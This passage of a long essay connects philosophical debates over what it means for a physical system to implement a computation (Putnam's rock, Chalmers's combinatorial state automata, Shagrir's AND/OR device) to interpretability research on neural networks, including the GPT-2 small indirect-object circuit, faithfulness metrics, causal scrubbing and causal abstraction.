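If a word processor must have inputs and outputs of the right physical kind, a wall can't implement one, because it takes no keystrokes and displays no text. Putnam accepted that inputs and outputs can't be mapped as freely as internal states. But he argued that a system implements every automaton that shares its input-output behavior, whatever happens inside it.

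Chalmers shows that a system with a dial and a record of all its past inputs can count as implementing any computation with the same inputs and outputs. His example is a box that outputs 0 whatever number someone enters. A second machine calculates exhaustively whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way, so nobody could tell the two apart from outside. If the box also has a tape recorder, each history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, which we can map to the state the prime tester would be in after the same history. The mapping would still give the right state if the inputs had been different, because the tape would have been different too. The dial provides physical states to map to any of the prime tester's states that no input leads to. By the definition, the box is therefore testing numbers for primality.

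If we describe machines as simple automata, any machine with a good enough memory, including a neural network, counts as using both of two methods that would give the same answers. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but thinks it is unavoidable under that description. It is much closer to the problem with neural networks than Putnam's rock is, because people disagree about which of two such methods a network uses, while nobody proposes that a rock adds numbers.

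### States made of parts

Chalmers's solution uses what he calls combinatorial state automata (CSAs), machines whose states are lists of components, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. Each component has a rule that determines its next value from the input and the current values of the components. To implement a CSA, a system needs a separate physical region for each component, and the regions must make the right transitions for every possible combination of their values.

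The tape recorder fails because the mapping must hold for every combination of component states. Suppose a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) has three components, and we give each of the three corresponding physical regions a record of its own past. The first region's next state then depends only on its own record and the new input. But in an interesting CSA, the first component's next value also depends on the second component. If we changed only the second region, the first would carry on as before, and the mapping would be wrong.

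We could fix this by having every region copy the records of all three at every step. The records would then triple in length each time, so after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers notes that the system would soon be larger than the known universe, so no rock can do this. He concedes that such a system would meet his definition if it could exist, but he thinks it should not count. He suggests requiring that a uniform mechanism underlie each transition, or that the mapped states be causally relevant to what the system does, but he leaves the details open.

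Sprevak's main objection is to the requirement that components occupy separate regions, which is almost all that rules out trivial implementations. Listing the components is not enough, because any list of numbers can be turned into a single number. For example, the list 2, 1, 1 becomes 2² × 3¹ × 5¹ = 60. This turns the CSA back into an ordinary automaton with the same states and transitions, and Chalmers has already admitted that implementations of ordinary automata are too easy to find. Whether his account avoids the vacuity objection therefore depends on what makes two parts of a system separate.

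Requiring each component of a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) to have its own physical region seems too strict. A computer could store several values as radio signals of different frequencies that fill the same space. Some early computers stored data as pulses traveling one after another through the same tube of mercury. In a modern computer, a value can move from one place in memory to another during a calculation. Chalmers raises this last problem and is open to a looser requirement. Some requirement of this kind is still needed, because without one any system that implements the ordinary automaton would also implement the CSA.

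Sprevak also argues that separate regions aren't enough. He divides a rock into adjacent regions, uses Putnam's method to find an automaton in each, and treats whatever crosses the borders as messages between them. The whole rock then goes through the states of the CSA, though it is less clear that it would do so for every combination of values. Sprevak says the argument is not hard to extend to runs that didn't happen, but he doesn't show how the extension would avoid the explosive growth that Chalmers calculated. His examples of computers that store values in overlapping places are more convincing.

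They are also more relevant to neural networks, where one activation may contribute to several quantities and one quantity may be spread over many activations. Geiger and colleagues treat a CSA as a causal model whose variables are the components. The strictest version of their theory, "constructive abstraction", keeps something like Chalmers's requirement: each of the algorithm's variables gets its own set of activations, and no two sets overlap. But they also allow a "translation", in which an invertible function first replaces the network's variables with new ones that may each combine many of the old. The new variables may be separate from each other even though the parts of the network that carry them overlap. This accommodates the radio and the mercury tube, but one then has to specify which translations are acceptable.

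### When the mapping does the work

Someone who uses the box with the tape recorder to test for primes has to run the prime tester herself to find out which of its states corresponds to the tape. Similarly, the rock's states only distinguish one minute from another, so to decide whether r3 should count as A or B, one must first work out what the machine does in its third step.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this into a general reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). His example was a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. To use it, one would have to encode a chess position in the water at the top and decode a move from the water at the bottom. Aaronson conjectured that any chess program that consults the waterfall could be replaced by an equally good one that doesn't and needs about as much time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes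 nothing to the chess. A calculator does contribute, because working out which keys to press and reading the display is far less work than multiplying two long numbers. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* also uses computational complexity to argue against the rock and wall examples.

This seems to merit more attention than philosophers usually give it, because it provides one explanation of what is wrong with the rock, the tape recorder and the bare wires of the previous section. It also doesn't depend on the observer, since the resources a calculation requires are a mathematical fact once we agree on the basic operations.

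What matters is how much work it takes to apply a mapping, not how hard the mapping is to find. For example, cryptographers have designed ways for a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Someone with the key can read the result quickly, while someone without it could search for the right mapping for longer than the age of the universe. The computer is surely adding the numbers in either case.

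A more serious difficulty is that many of the tasks in dispute are easy. The reply depends on a difference between the work done by the mapping and the work required by the task. That difference can be enormous in chess, but adding two digits takes so little work that even a modest decoder could do it without the network's help. Two competing mappings can also require almost the same amount of work, as they do for the network with h = 5x.

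### Mechanisms and their functions

Gualtiero Piccinini thinks philosophers have put too much weight on mappings. *Computational implementation* (Ritchie and Piccinini 2018) starts from the ordinary view that digital computers compute and rocks don't. On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism, with parts organized to do something, and one of its functions is to compute. It computes by manipulating states according to a rule that concerns only the differences between the states, not what they are made of. A calculator has parts whose function is to do this, whereas no part of a rock has the function of going from state A to state B.

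In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Piccinini also put limits on the mapping itself. On their "robust mapping account", the system's physical states must carry the information that the computational description attributes to them, and the person who draws up the mapping can't supply it. The rock fails this requirement because we supplied the information about which minutes should count as A.

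The best objection to the mechanistic account comes from a device that Oron Shagrir has described. It has two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
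| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Under the first code, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. Under the second, the output is 1 if at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Both mappings are simple, and both hold for every input, including those never tried. The device has one mechanism, and we can't determine which function it computes by describing that mechanism in more detail.

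A mechanist can reply that the device's function depends on what it is connected to. If it is connected to a lamp that comes on only at high voltage, its function is to compute AND. This is a reasonable reply, similar to how the display settled what high voltage meant for the adder, but it helps less with the intermediate steps of a neural network. Training rewards a network for its outputs, so it gives the whole network a function, such as adding, but it doesn't favor one intermediate step over another that leads to the same output.

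Shagrir argues that some systems implement several complex automata at once in this way, which is a much weaker conclusion than Putnam's. Chalmers accepts that a computer can implement many automata, and says that the notion of implementation would be vacuous only if every system implemented every automaton. But a researcher who wants to identify the one algorithm that a network runs has a problem even if there are only two candidates.

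### What the states represent

Several philosophers think that what a device's physical states represent settles such cases. If the middle voltage in Shagrir's device represents "false", the device computes AND, and if it represents "true", the device computes OR. Shagrir defends this "semantic view" in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. Sprevak is also inclined to think that what physical features represent explains what makes them separate parts in Chalmers's sense, so two radio frequencies could count as separate.

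Michael Rescorla imagines a machine that finds greatest common divisors for people who write numbers in base 10. When someone enters 12 and 18, the machine displays 6. He then imagines a physically identical machine used by people who write in base 13. For them, "12" means fifteen and "18" means twenty-one, whose greatest common divisor is three, so the machine's answer is wrong. Rescorla concludes that only the first machine implements Euclid's algorithm, although the same things happen inside both.

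However, Rescorla doesn't think that every computation involves content. A machine can reverse strings of letters whether or not the strings mean anything, which is a problem for the view that content is always necessary. In *Computational Implementation* (2016), he also declines to define implementation in other terms. He treats it as a primitive concept, comparing it with *cause* and *knowledge*, which philosophers have never managed to reduce to anything simpler. It is hard to prove him wrong, but a primitive concept is not much use when two people disagree about whether a system implements a computation. Sprevak also points out that if physics ends up with a list of basic particles and forces, implementation should not have to be on it.

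The strongest objection to the semantic view is that it has to say where content comes from. If content comes from the people who use the machine, then computation depends on minds and can't explain them, which is close to Searle's original point. Users also tend to settle what a network's inputs and outputs mean, but not what its hidden activations mean. If content instead comes from a state's role in the system, then one must already know what the system is doing to work out that content. Geiger and colleagues accept something like this. On the view they describe, what an internal state represents depends partly on which algorithm the system implements. Using representation to decide between two algorithms is then circular, unless something else, such as what typically causes the state, helps fix its content.

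### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*Computation in Context* (2024) reports that the simple mapping account, on which any mapping will do, is widely thought to be untenable despite its attractions. Philosophers haven't agreed on a replacement. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) include "triviality and counterfactual problems" among fourteen kinds of objection to the idea that digital systems could be conscious. They treat what makes two physical processes carry out the same method as an open question, with Putnam and Searle on one side and Chalmers and Piccinini on the other.

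Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, think the two sides are partly arguing about different things. They discuss Alexander Lerchner's recent argument that the same sequence of voltages can be read as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, as the same music backward, or as stock prices. Ma and Kanai grant that such readings are up to the observer, but the observer doesn't decide whether a voltage opens a gate, or what would have happened if someone had changed the voltage. They therefore separate the labels we attach to states from the choice of which physical conditions to group together, and from the level of detail at which the system's own causal organization shows up. On their view, we can choose the labels freely, but the groupings have to predict what happens when someone disturbs the system.

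This is a sensible answer to Lerchner and Putnam, but it has an awkward consequence for networks. Ma and Kanai require an intrinsic property to stay the same when one relabels the system's variables in a way that preserves their structure. In the network with h = 5x, changing the hidden unit's description from 2x to x + 1 is such a relabeling. By their standard, it is a fact about the network that its hidden unit carries the input and that the output depends on it, but whether the unit holds 2x or x + 1 looks like a matter of labels. Ma and Kanai are writing about consciousness and may accept this result, but many claims about algorithms in networks are about such differences.

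### Dividing up a network's activations

Neural network researchers ran into Putnam's problem in the early 1990s, while training recurrent networks. These networks process a sequence one symbol at a time and feed their activations back in at each step, so earlier symbols can affect how they process later ones. A network might learn, for example, to accept strings with an even number of 1s. To find out how the networks did this, researchers such as C. Lee Giles and his colleagues extracted finite automata from them. They divided the range of each hidden unit into a few intervals, which cut the activation space into boxes, then treated each box as a state and recorded which symbols took the network from one box to another.

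In *Fool's Gold* (1993), John Kolen criticized methods that extract a finite automaton from a network by dividing its activation space into boxes. Some networks are so sensitive to small differences in their activations that two activation vectors in the same box can soon end up far apart. Kolen showed that the extracted automaton could then be an artifact of the coarse measurements. Kolen and Jordan Pollack went further in *The Observers' Paradox* (1995), arguing that two observers who measure the same system differently can put it in different classes of computational complexity without either making a mistake.

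The sequence of states an observer sees in a system depends on how the observer divides up its values. For example, let x be a number between 0 and 1. At each step, we double x and subtract 1 if the result is 1 or more. Starting from 6/7, x goes to 5/7, then 3/7, then back to 6/7. An observer who counts values of 0.5 and above as high sees high, high, low, repeating. An observer who puts the line at 0.75 sees high, low, low, repeating.

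If they try many starting points, the first observer will find that every sequence of highs and lows can occur, so a machine with one state describes everything she sees. The second will never see a single low between two highs, because once the value drops below 0.75, it stays there for at least two steps. He needs a machine with three states to keep track of this. Both descriptions are accurate, and nothing about x favors a line at 0.5 over a line at 0.75.

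Mike Casey gave the most important reply in a 1996 paper in *Neural Computation*. He proved that if a recurrent network reliably does the work of a finite automaton despite noise, its activations must fall into regions that correspond to the states of the smallest automaton for the task. The argument resembles the Myhill-Nerode theorem from the previous section. Suppose that a network must output whether it has received an odd number of 1s, and that small random disturbances affect its activations at every step. Consider the set of activation vectors it could reach after an odd number of 1s, and the set it could reach after an even number. If the two sets shared a vector, the network would process later symbols from that vector in the same way in both cases, and its output would be wrong in one of them. The sets therefore cannot overlap, and a 1 must move the network from one set to the other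 while a 0 keeps it in the same set, as the automaton's table requires.

An observer can still cut each region into smaller pieces, but merging the odd region with the even one is a mistake. Kolen's cases don't contradict this, because they aren't reliable in Casey's sense. In the doubling system, an error of 0.001 grows more than a thousandfold in ten steps, so a little noise soon makes its behavior unpredictable. Noise also limits the tape recorder trick. If disturbances blur any two values closer than 0.001, a unit with a range from 0 to 1 has only about 1,000 usable levels, too few to give each of the 1,024 possible ten-bit histories its own.

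Casey's theorem is probably the best answer yet to Putnam for neural networks, since it derives the mapping from what the network can reliably do. But like the Myhill-Nerode theorem, it recovers only the distinctions needed to produce the outputs. The smallest automaton that always outputs 0 has a single state, so we can't use Casey's theorem to determine whether a network that always outputs 0 internally tests whether its inputs are prime.

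It is also less informative about today's language models than about small recurrent networks. A language model keeps the text it has read available at every step, up to some maximum length, so it has almost exactly the kind of memory Chalmers added to his box. Under his definition for simple automata, a model would therefore implement every automaton that gives the same outputs, at least for texts that fit in its memory. Researchers avoid this by looking for algorithms with several variables and intervening on each, which is close to what Chalmers proposed with his CSAs. They still have to decide how freely a mapping may mix the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proved in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a mapping with no limit on its complexity can match any network to any algorithm.

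## Labelled attention heads in GPT-2 small

Interpretability researchers often describe what individual parts of a trained network do, and rarely use mappings of unlimited complexity. The best-known example of such a description concerns sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should continue with "Juana". Juana is the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI.

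In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) claimed that GPT-2 small does this task by implementing an algorithm with three steps: find every name in the sentence, remove any name that occurs more than once, and output the name that remains.

### Which heads do what

A language model keeps a vector of activations for each word, and each layer adds to it. An attention head compares the current word's vector with the vectors of that word and earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then copies some information from the heavily weighted words into the current word's vector. Researchers say the head "attends" to those words.

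GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Wang and colleagues' circuit, the parts of the model they think perform the task, contains 26 of these heads in seven groups.

| Group | Job in the mango sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "Kristi" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "Kristi", attend to the first and pass on its position |
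| Induction heads | Pass on the same position by attending to the word after the first "Kristi" |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "Kristi" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Juana" and copy it to the output |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy "Juana" if someone disables the name movers |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

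The evidence came mainly from activation patching (also called an interchange intervention), in which an experimenter replaces some of a model's activations with those from a different input. Wang and colleagues used path patching, a selective version in which the replacement reaches only one chosen destination. They took the replacements from sentences with three unrelated names, such as "Ana and Pavel found a mango. Ruth gave it to", which have no repeated name to remove.

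They measured the effect with logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and a gap of that size makes one word about 35 times as probable as the other. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 percent for the same model, presumably because the right name had to beat every other word in that test, not just the other name.

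Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output and first found three heads in late layers whose direct effect on the logits strongly favored the right name. On average, these heads put 59 percent of their attention on that name. To check whether the heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five results more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. This is good evidence for the label "name mover", because the test concerns what the heads' weights do to any name.

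The researchers next found four heads, the S-inhibition heads, that influence where the name movers attend. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first mention of the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads carry a signal about which name occurs twice and a stronger one about where it first occurred. The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching those heads from sentences with the names in different positions did at least 88 percent as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, compared with less than 8 percent when the sentences had a different name in the same position.

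The position signal also suits a different algorithm, used in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Its only intermediate variable records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, and its last step picks the second name for ABAB or the first for ABBA. With two names, this always gives the same answer as removing the repeated one, and a signal about where the repeated name first occurred would be enough to run the algorithm. Only the weaker signal, about the name itself, favors Wang and colleagues' version.

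### Three scores for a circuit

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues switched off all the heads outside it using mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the information that a name should come next, but loses which name it is. They did not ablate the MLPs, the layers of ordinary units that alternate with the attention layers. The circuit kept 3.10 of the original logit difference of 3.56, giving it a faithfulness score of 87 percent.

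A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model contains two copies of a circuit and needs only one, either copy will reproduce its behavior. GPT-2 small has a similar redundancy. When all three name movers were disabled, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads compensated. The researchers suggest that the cause may be dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

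They therefore also required completeness, meaning that disabling any set of heads in the circuit should affect the isolated circuit as much as the whole model. The circuit did well on this test when they chose the sets at random or disabled one group at a time. But when they searched for the worst sets, the gap between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, which is 87 percent of the original logit difference.

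The third score, minimality, checks that every head in the circuit matters in some conditions. Each head made a difference of at least 1 percent, which is a low threshold. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so it was at least as faithful as the circuit of 26 heads. Only the completeness tests favored the larger circuit, and both circuits did badly on the test that searched for the worst sets.

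### How the score depends on the method

A companion post from Redwood Research, the AI safety organization where the team worked, describes an early mistake. The researchers first took their averages from ordinary IOI sentences, all of which repeat a name. The average output of a duplicate token head therefore still indicated that a name was repeated, though not which one. As a result, replacing these heads' outputs with the averages seemed to do little harm, even though the heads detect the repetition.

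Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried several other reasonable methods on the same circuit. The score went up when they cut connections between heads instead of switching off whole heads. It went down when they used activations from single sentences instead of averages, or switched heads off at every word instead of only where the circuit didn't need them. Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent and others below zero. The version closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues described, with separate connections and specific word positions, had a median score well above 100 percent.

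The score depends even on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across sentences, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives a much higher average, because some sentences have enormous scores. If the logit difference in favor of the right name is 0.01 in the full model and 3 in the circuit, that sentence scores 30,000 percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

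Some of this sensitivity is harmless. Setting a head's output to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test must include the components that make the model output a name at all. Mean ablation treats those components as background, much as we do the power supply when we say that an electronic circuit adds. Researchers can test for a circuit with or without them, as long as they say which. But it's harder to justify a score that depends on when researchers take the average, since the claim about GPT-2 is the same either way.

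Other published circuits are also rough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests six and finds that removing 20 percent of the connections from two of them has little effect.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tries to specify what a researcher commits to when she claims that a network implements an algorithm. She has to supply a diagram of the network's computation, a smaller diagram of the algorithm, and a mapping from each node of the smaller diagram to a node of the larger one. These determine which activations she should be able to swap without changing the network's behavior.

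Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, node D combines the results, and node C doesn't matter. Two example inputs are (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4).

- A can take its activation from the other input, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
- B can't, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't.
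- D can, because each input has at least one number greater than 3 in the first two places.
- C can take its activation from any input at all.

Causal scrubbing makes all permitted kinds of swap at once, working backward from the output and choosing the replacements at random. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after the swaps.

The hypothesis specifies which inputs are interchangeable at each node, but not how to turn an activation into a value. Redwood Research accepts that this makes the test weaker, because it can't distinguish two properties that always go together in the data. In the network with h = 5x, for example, two inputs have the same 2x exactly when they have the same x + 1, so both hypotheses permit the same swaps and causal scrubbing can't distinguish them. It tests what Ma and Kanai call the groupings but doesn't constrain the labels.

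Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that checks whether the parentheses in a sequence balance. Three versions of Redwood's explanation recovered 88, 84 and 72 percent of the network's performance, with the most detailed version scoring lowest. Even these percentages overstate how good the explanation is, because zero percent is defined as the network's loss, or penalty for bad predictions, when the right answers are shuffled, and a very confident network has a very high loss on shuffled answers. In the 72 percent test the loss was 1.22, while ignoring the sequence and always giving a 26 percent chance that it balanced would result in a loss of 0.57.

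Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, later tested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing. The scrubbed model kept 50 percent of the logit difference when he let information pass through any MLP along the circuit's paths, and 22 percent under a stricter hypothesis. The results varied greatly from sentence to sentence. If they followed a bell curve, the scrubbed model would prefer the wrong name about one time in five in the first test and one time in three in the second, compared with 0.7 percent of the time for GPT-2 small itself. These results suggest that the circuit is a poor substitute for the full model. Variengien still thinks it is among the best small sets of paths for describing what the model does, but he concludes that many other paths matter too.

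Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both projects, wrote a few months later that he was "pretty confused" about what causal scrubbing scores mean. He now thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and says the negative results led his team to give up interpretability.

### Probes, sparse features and attribution graphs

Other methods map directions in a layer's activations instead of whole heads. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to predict a property from the activations, such as whether the repeated name came first. If the probe is linear, it gives each activation vector h a value

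w · h + b

where the weights w pick out a direction and b is a constant. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but later layers may ignore it. To find out whether they use it, one has to change the activations along that direction and see what happens to the output.

A powerful enough probe can also work out the property itself rather than read it from the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recounts how researchers tried to limit a probe's ability to memorize, to balance its accuracy against its complexity, or to choose the probe with the shortest description, but they never settled how to address the problem.

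A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time. Nobody has to choose a property in advance. Researchers call the directions features and label them afterward, usually by looking at the texts that activate them most. The reconstruction is never perfect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists instability among the known failures, since training with a different random seed can produce different features. This instability makes it hard to argue that one set of features is the model's own.

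In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used features to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches its answer to one prompt. They first built a replacement model, in which sparse features approximate the MLPs and the attention layers are unchanged. Each arrow in the graph shows how much one feature contributes directly to another. The graph also contains error terms, which are the differences between the outputs of the real MLPs and those of their replacements. If an MLP outputs 10 and the features give 8, the error term is 2. Adding the error terms makes the totals match the original model exactly on that prompt whether or not the features are right, so the match is no evidence that they are.

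The method also fixes the attention weights at their values on that prompt. For the mango sentence, a graph could show "Juana" reaching the output but not why the name movers attended to "Juana" instead of "Kristi", which is most of what the three-step algorithm is supposed to explain.

In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behavior. They say circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that researchers still tend to report favorable examples and leave out simple baselines. With some newer methods, researchers look for a separate circuit for each prompt. These circuits can fit more closely but reveal less about what the model does in general.

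Researchers have also begun to give this work to AI agents. The IOI circuit is an appealing test because the answer is already published, but the models may have memorized that answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes the description GPT-5 gave when asked about the circuit. An agent that identifies the name movers may therefore only be recalling them from the published work.

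### Heads and logic gates

The vacuity objection has little force against Wang and colleagues' account because they used the model's existing heads and couldn't regroup the activations to suit the algorithm. A typical head also fails the copying test that the name movers pass. Matching the same task to untrained models takes a much freer mapping. But the account is still much looser than the mapping for an adder on a digital chip.

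The researchers chose their labels after looking at the heads, whereas the chip's designer fixed the code in advance. The heads can still implement the algorithm, just as a chip still adds if its manual is lost, but the labels need to be tested on new material. Wang and colleagues did some of this testing. For example, they showed that the duplicate token heads also detect repeats in random sequences of words. They also chose a task they expected to be easy to interpret, a choice the companion post calls "streetlight interpretability". Their success is therefore weak evidence of how often one could find an algorithm for some other behavior.

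A mapping can be limited to certain prompts, just as the adder only works for voltages in a specified range, but it should hold throughout that range, and the claim shouldn't go beyond it. Wang and colleagues used fifteen sentence templates, then tried passages that repeat both names. In one, John and Mary go to a store, an extra sentence mentions that Mary had a good day, and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. The model gave a higher probability to the wrong name in 23 percent of such passages, compared with 0.4 percent when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues had predicted that repeating both names would cause more errors. But the three-step algorithm would remove both names and have nothing left to output, while the model still gave a higher probability to the right name 77 percent of the time.

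In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways a model might handle new kinds of prompt: it might reuse the same components, those components might behave differently, or it might use other components. In any of these cases, the three-step algorithm at best describes what happens on the original templates.

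An account can also be partial without being false. We can describe an adder without describing the rest of the chip, because the rest either stays constant or affects the adder only through its input wires. It is less clear that GPT-2's MLPs meet either condition. The model can still do the task with almost any single MLP disabled, but it fails if all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled. Nobody has shown that they only provide a constant background, and if they help to decide between the names, the algorithm is missing a step.

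Approximation is harder to judge. *Causal Abstraction* describes the aim of the field as finding algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network, so some error is allowed. Small errors in an adder's voltages don't change its bits, and an approximate mapping could meet a similar standard if its errors were too small to change the algorithm's output. The three-step algorithm outputs a name but doesn't specify how strongly to prefer it. A circuit that kept only half of the logit difference on every sentence would therefore match it perfectly, while a circuit that kept 100 percent on average could still often choose the wrong name. Wang and colleagues' circuit has this second problem to some degree, which averages don't show.

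The most serious difference is that the labels are in ordinary language. "S-inhibition" doesn't specify what to read from a head in the way that "high voltage means 1" specifies what to read from a wire. In GPT-5's summary, these heads lower the repeated name's logit directly, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they redirect the name movers' attention. Both descriptions fit the label. The account also assigns functions to parts of the model without matching states of the model to states of the algorithm. After its second step, the algorithm has a list of the remaining names, but nobody has identified which activations represent that list. Without that match, one can't check that translating before a step gives the same result as translating after it.

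Until someone supplies such a code, the claim that GPT-2 small implements the three-step algorithm is too vague to be true or false in the sense that applies to the adder. Causal scrubbing makes the claim more definite by specifying the groupings, but the circuit then does poorly. The claim that the name mover heads copy the names they attend to is much more definite, because it specifies the input, the expected output, and how often the heads produce it.

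## A network that compares pairs

Researchers have supplied complete code, which the three-step algorithm lacks, for a much smaller task than GPT-2's. They have also supplied what is probably the most exact definition of implementation now in use.

### Two checks and a comparison

The task comes from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and answers yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and no if they match within only one. The answer is yes for A, A, B, B (both pairs match) and for A, B, C, D (neither does), but no for A, B, C, C (only the second does).

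The task requires judging a relation between two relations. Geiger and colleagues report that humans and chimpanzees can do this, although chimpanzees and two-year-olds need some explicit help with symbols. Pigeons and other primates have not managed it. Some researchers argued that only a system that manipulates symbols could do it in a general way. Neural networks learned it quite well, which raised the question of whether they had learned the algorithm that psychologists had in mind.

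That algorithm has four inputs, A1 to A4, and three steps:

- B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise.

Engineers call this operation XNOR. It takes two bits and outputs 1 if they are equal, so the whole algorithm is three XNOR gates.

### A network built by hand

Geiger and colleagues describe a network with weights chosen by hand to carry out this algorithm. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer holds the positive parts of four differences:

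h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)
h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

Suppose every input is 0 or 1. If x1 and x2 are equal, h1 and h2 are both 0. If x1 and x2 differ, one of h1 and h2 is 1 and the other is 0. We can therefore read B1 as "h1 equals h2", and B2 as "h3 equals h4".

Let p be h1 + h2 and q be h3 + h4, so that p is 1 if the first pair differs and q is 1 if the second pair does. The next layer holds p, q, and the positive parts of p − q and q − p. The output unit combines them:

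y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

The network's answer is yes if y is 0 and no if y is positive.

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Before the max | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Yes |

The minus sign in front of 0.99 follows the formula for a similar network in *Causal Abstraction*. With a plus sign, two differing pairs would give 1.98 and the network would wrongly output "no".

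With inputs of 0 and 1, the network doesn't need the 0.99 term, because |p − q| alone gives the right answer. The term matters when a network encodes objects as other numbers. If the first pair differs by 3 and the second by 1, |p − q| is 2, which would give the answer no even though both pairs differ. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 makes the total negative, so the answer becomes yes.

We can test the mapping with an interchange intervention. While the network runs on the base input (1, 0, 1, 1), we set only the two units that stand for B1 to the values they take on the source input (1, 1, 0, 1).

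| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | B1 | B2 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Source | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Base with h1, h2 from source | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The algorithm changes in the same way. If we set B1 to 1, its value on the source input, then B1 and B2 are equal and C becomes 1. Both original runs output no, so the swap can't have produced yes by copying the source's answer. The network had to compare the result of a check from one run with the result of a check from the other.

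Everything after the first hidden layer depends only on p and q, so the four rows of the earlier table cover every swap of this kind. *Causal Abstraction* has a larger version with three shapes, 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to swap one check and 531,441 ways to swap both. Its companion code confirms that the network and the algorithm always agree.

The mapping has to leave some states of the network undefined, as the chip's mapping does with voltages between 0 and 1. If an experimenter forced h1 and h2 both to 1, they would be equal, so B1 should be 1, but p would be 2. With a matching second pair, y would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network would answer no where the algorithm answers yes. No input produces this state, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 can't both be positive. Interchange interventions avoid the problem because they only give a group of units values that the group takes in real runs.

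### From matching runs to a definition

The opening section required that translating a state before or after a step give the same result. Geiger and colleagues extend this requirement to interventions. Let L be the low-level model, here the network, and H the high-level model, here the algorithm. H is an **exact transformation** of L if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The symbols have the following meanings:

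- i is an intervention on the network. Choosing an input counts as one.
- L_i is the network after that intervention.
- Run gives the values of all the variables in a model once the computation has finished.
- τ (tau) translates the network's values into the algorithm's values.
- ω (omega) translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.

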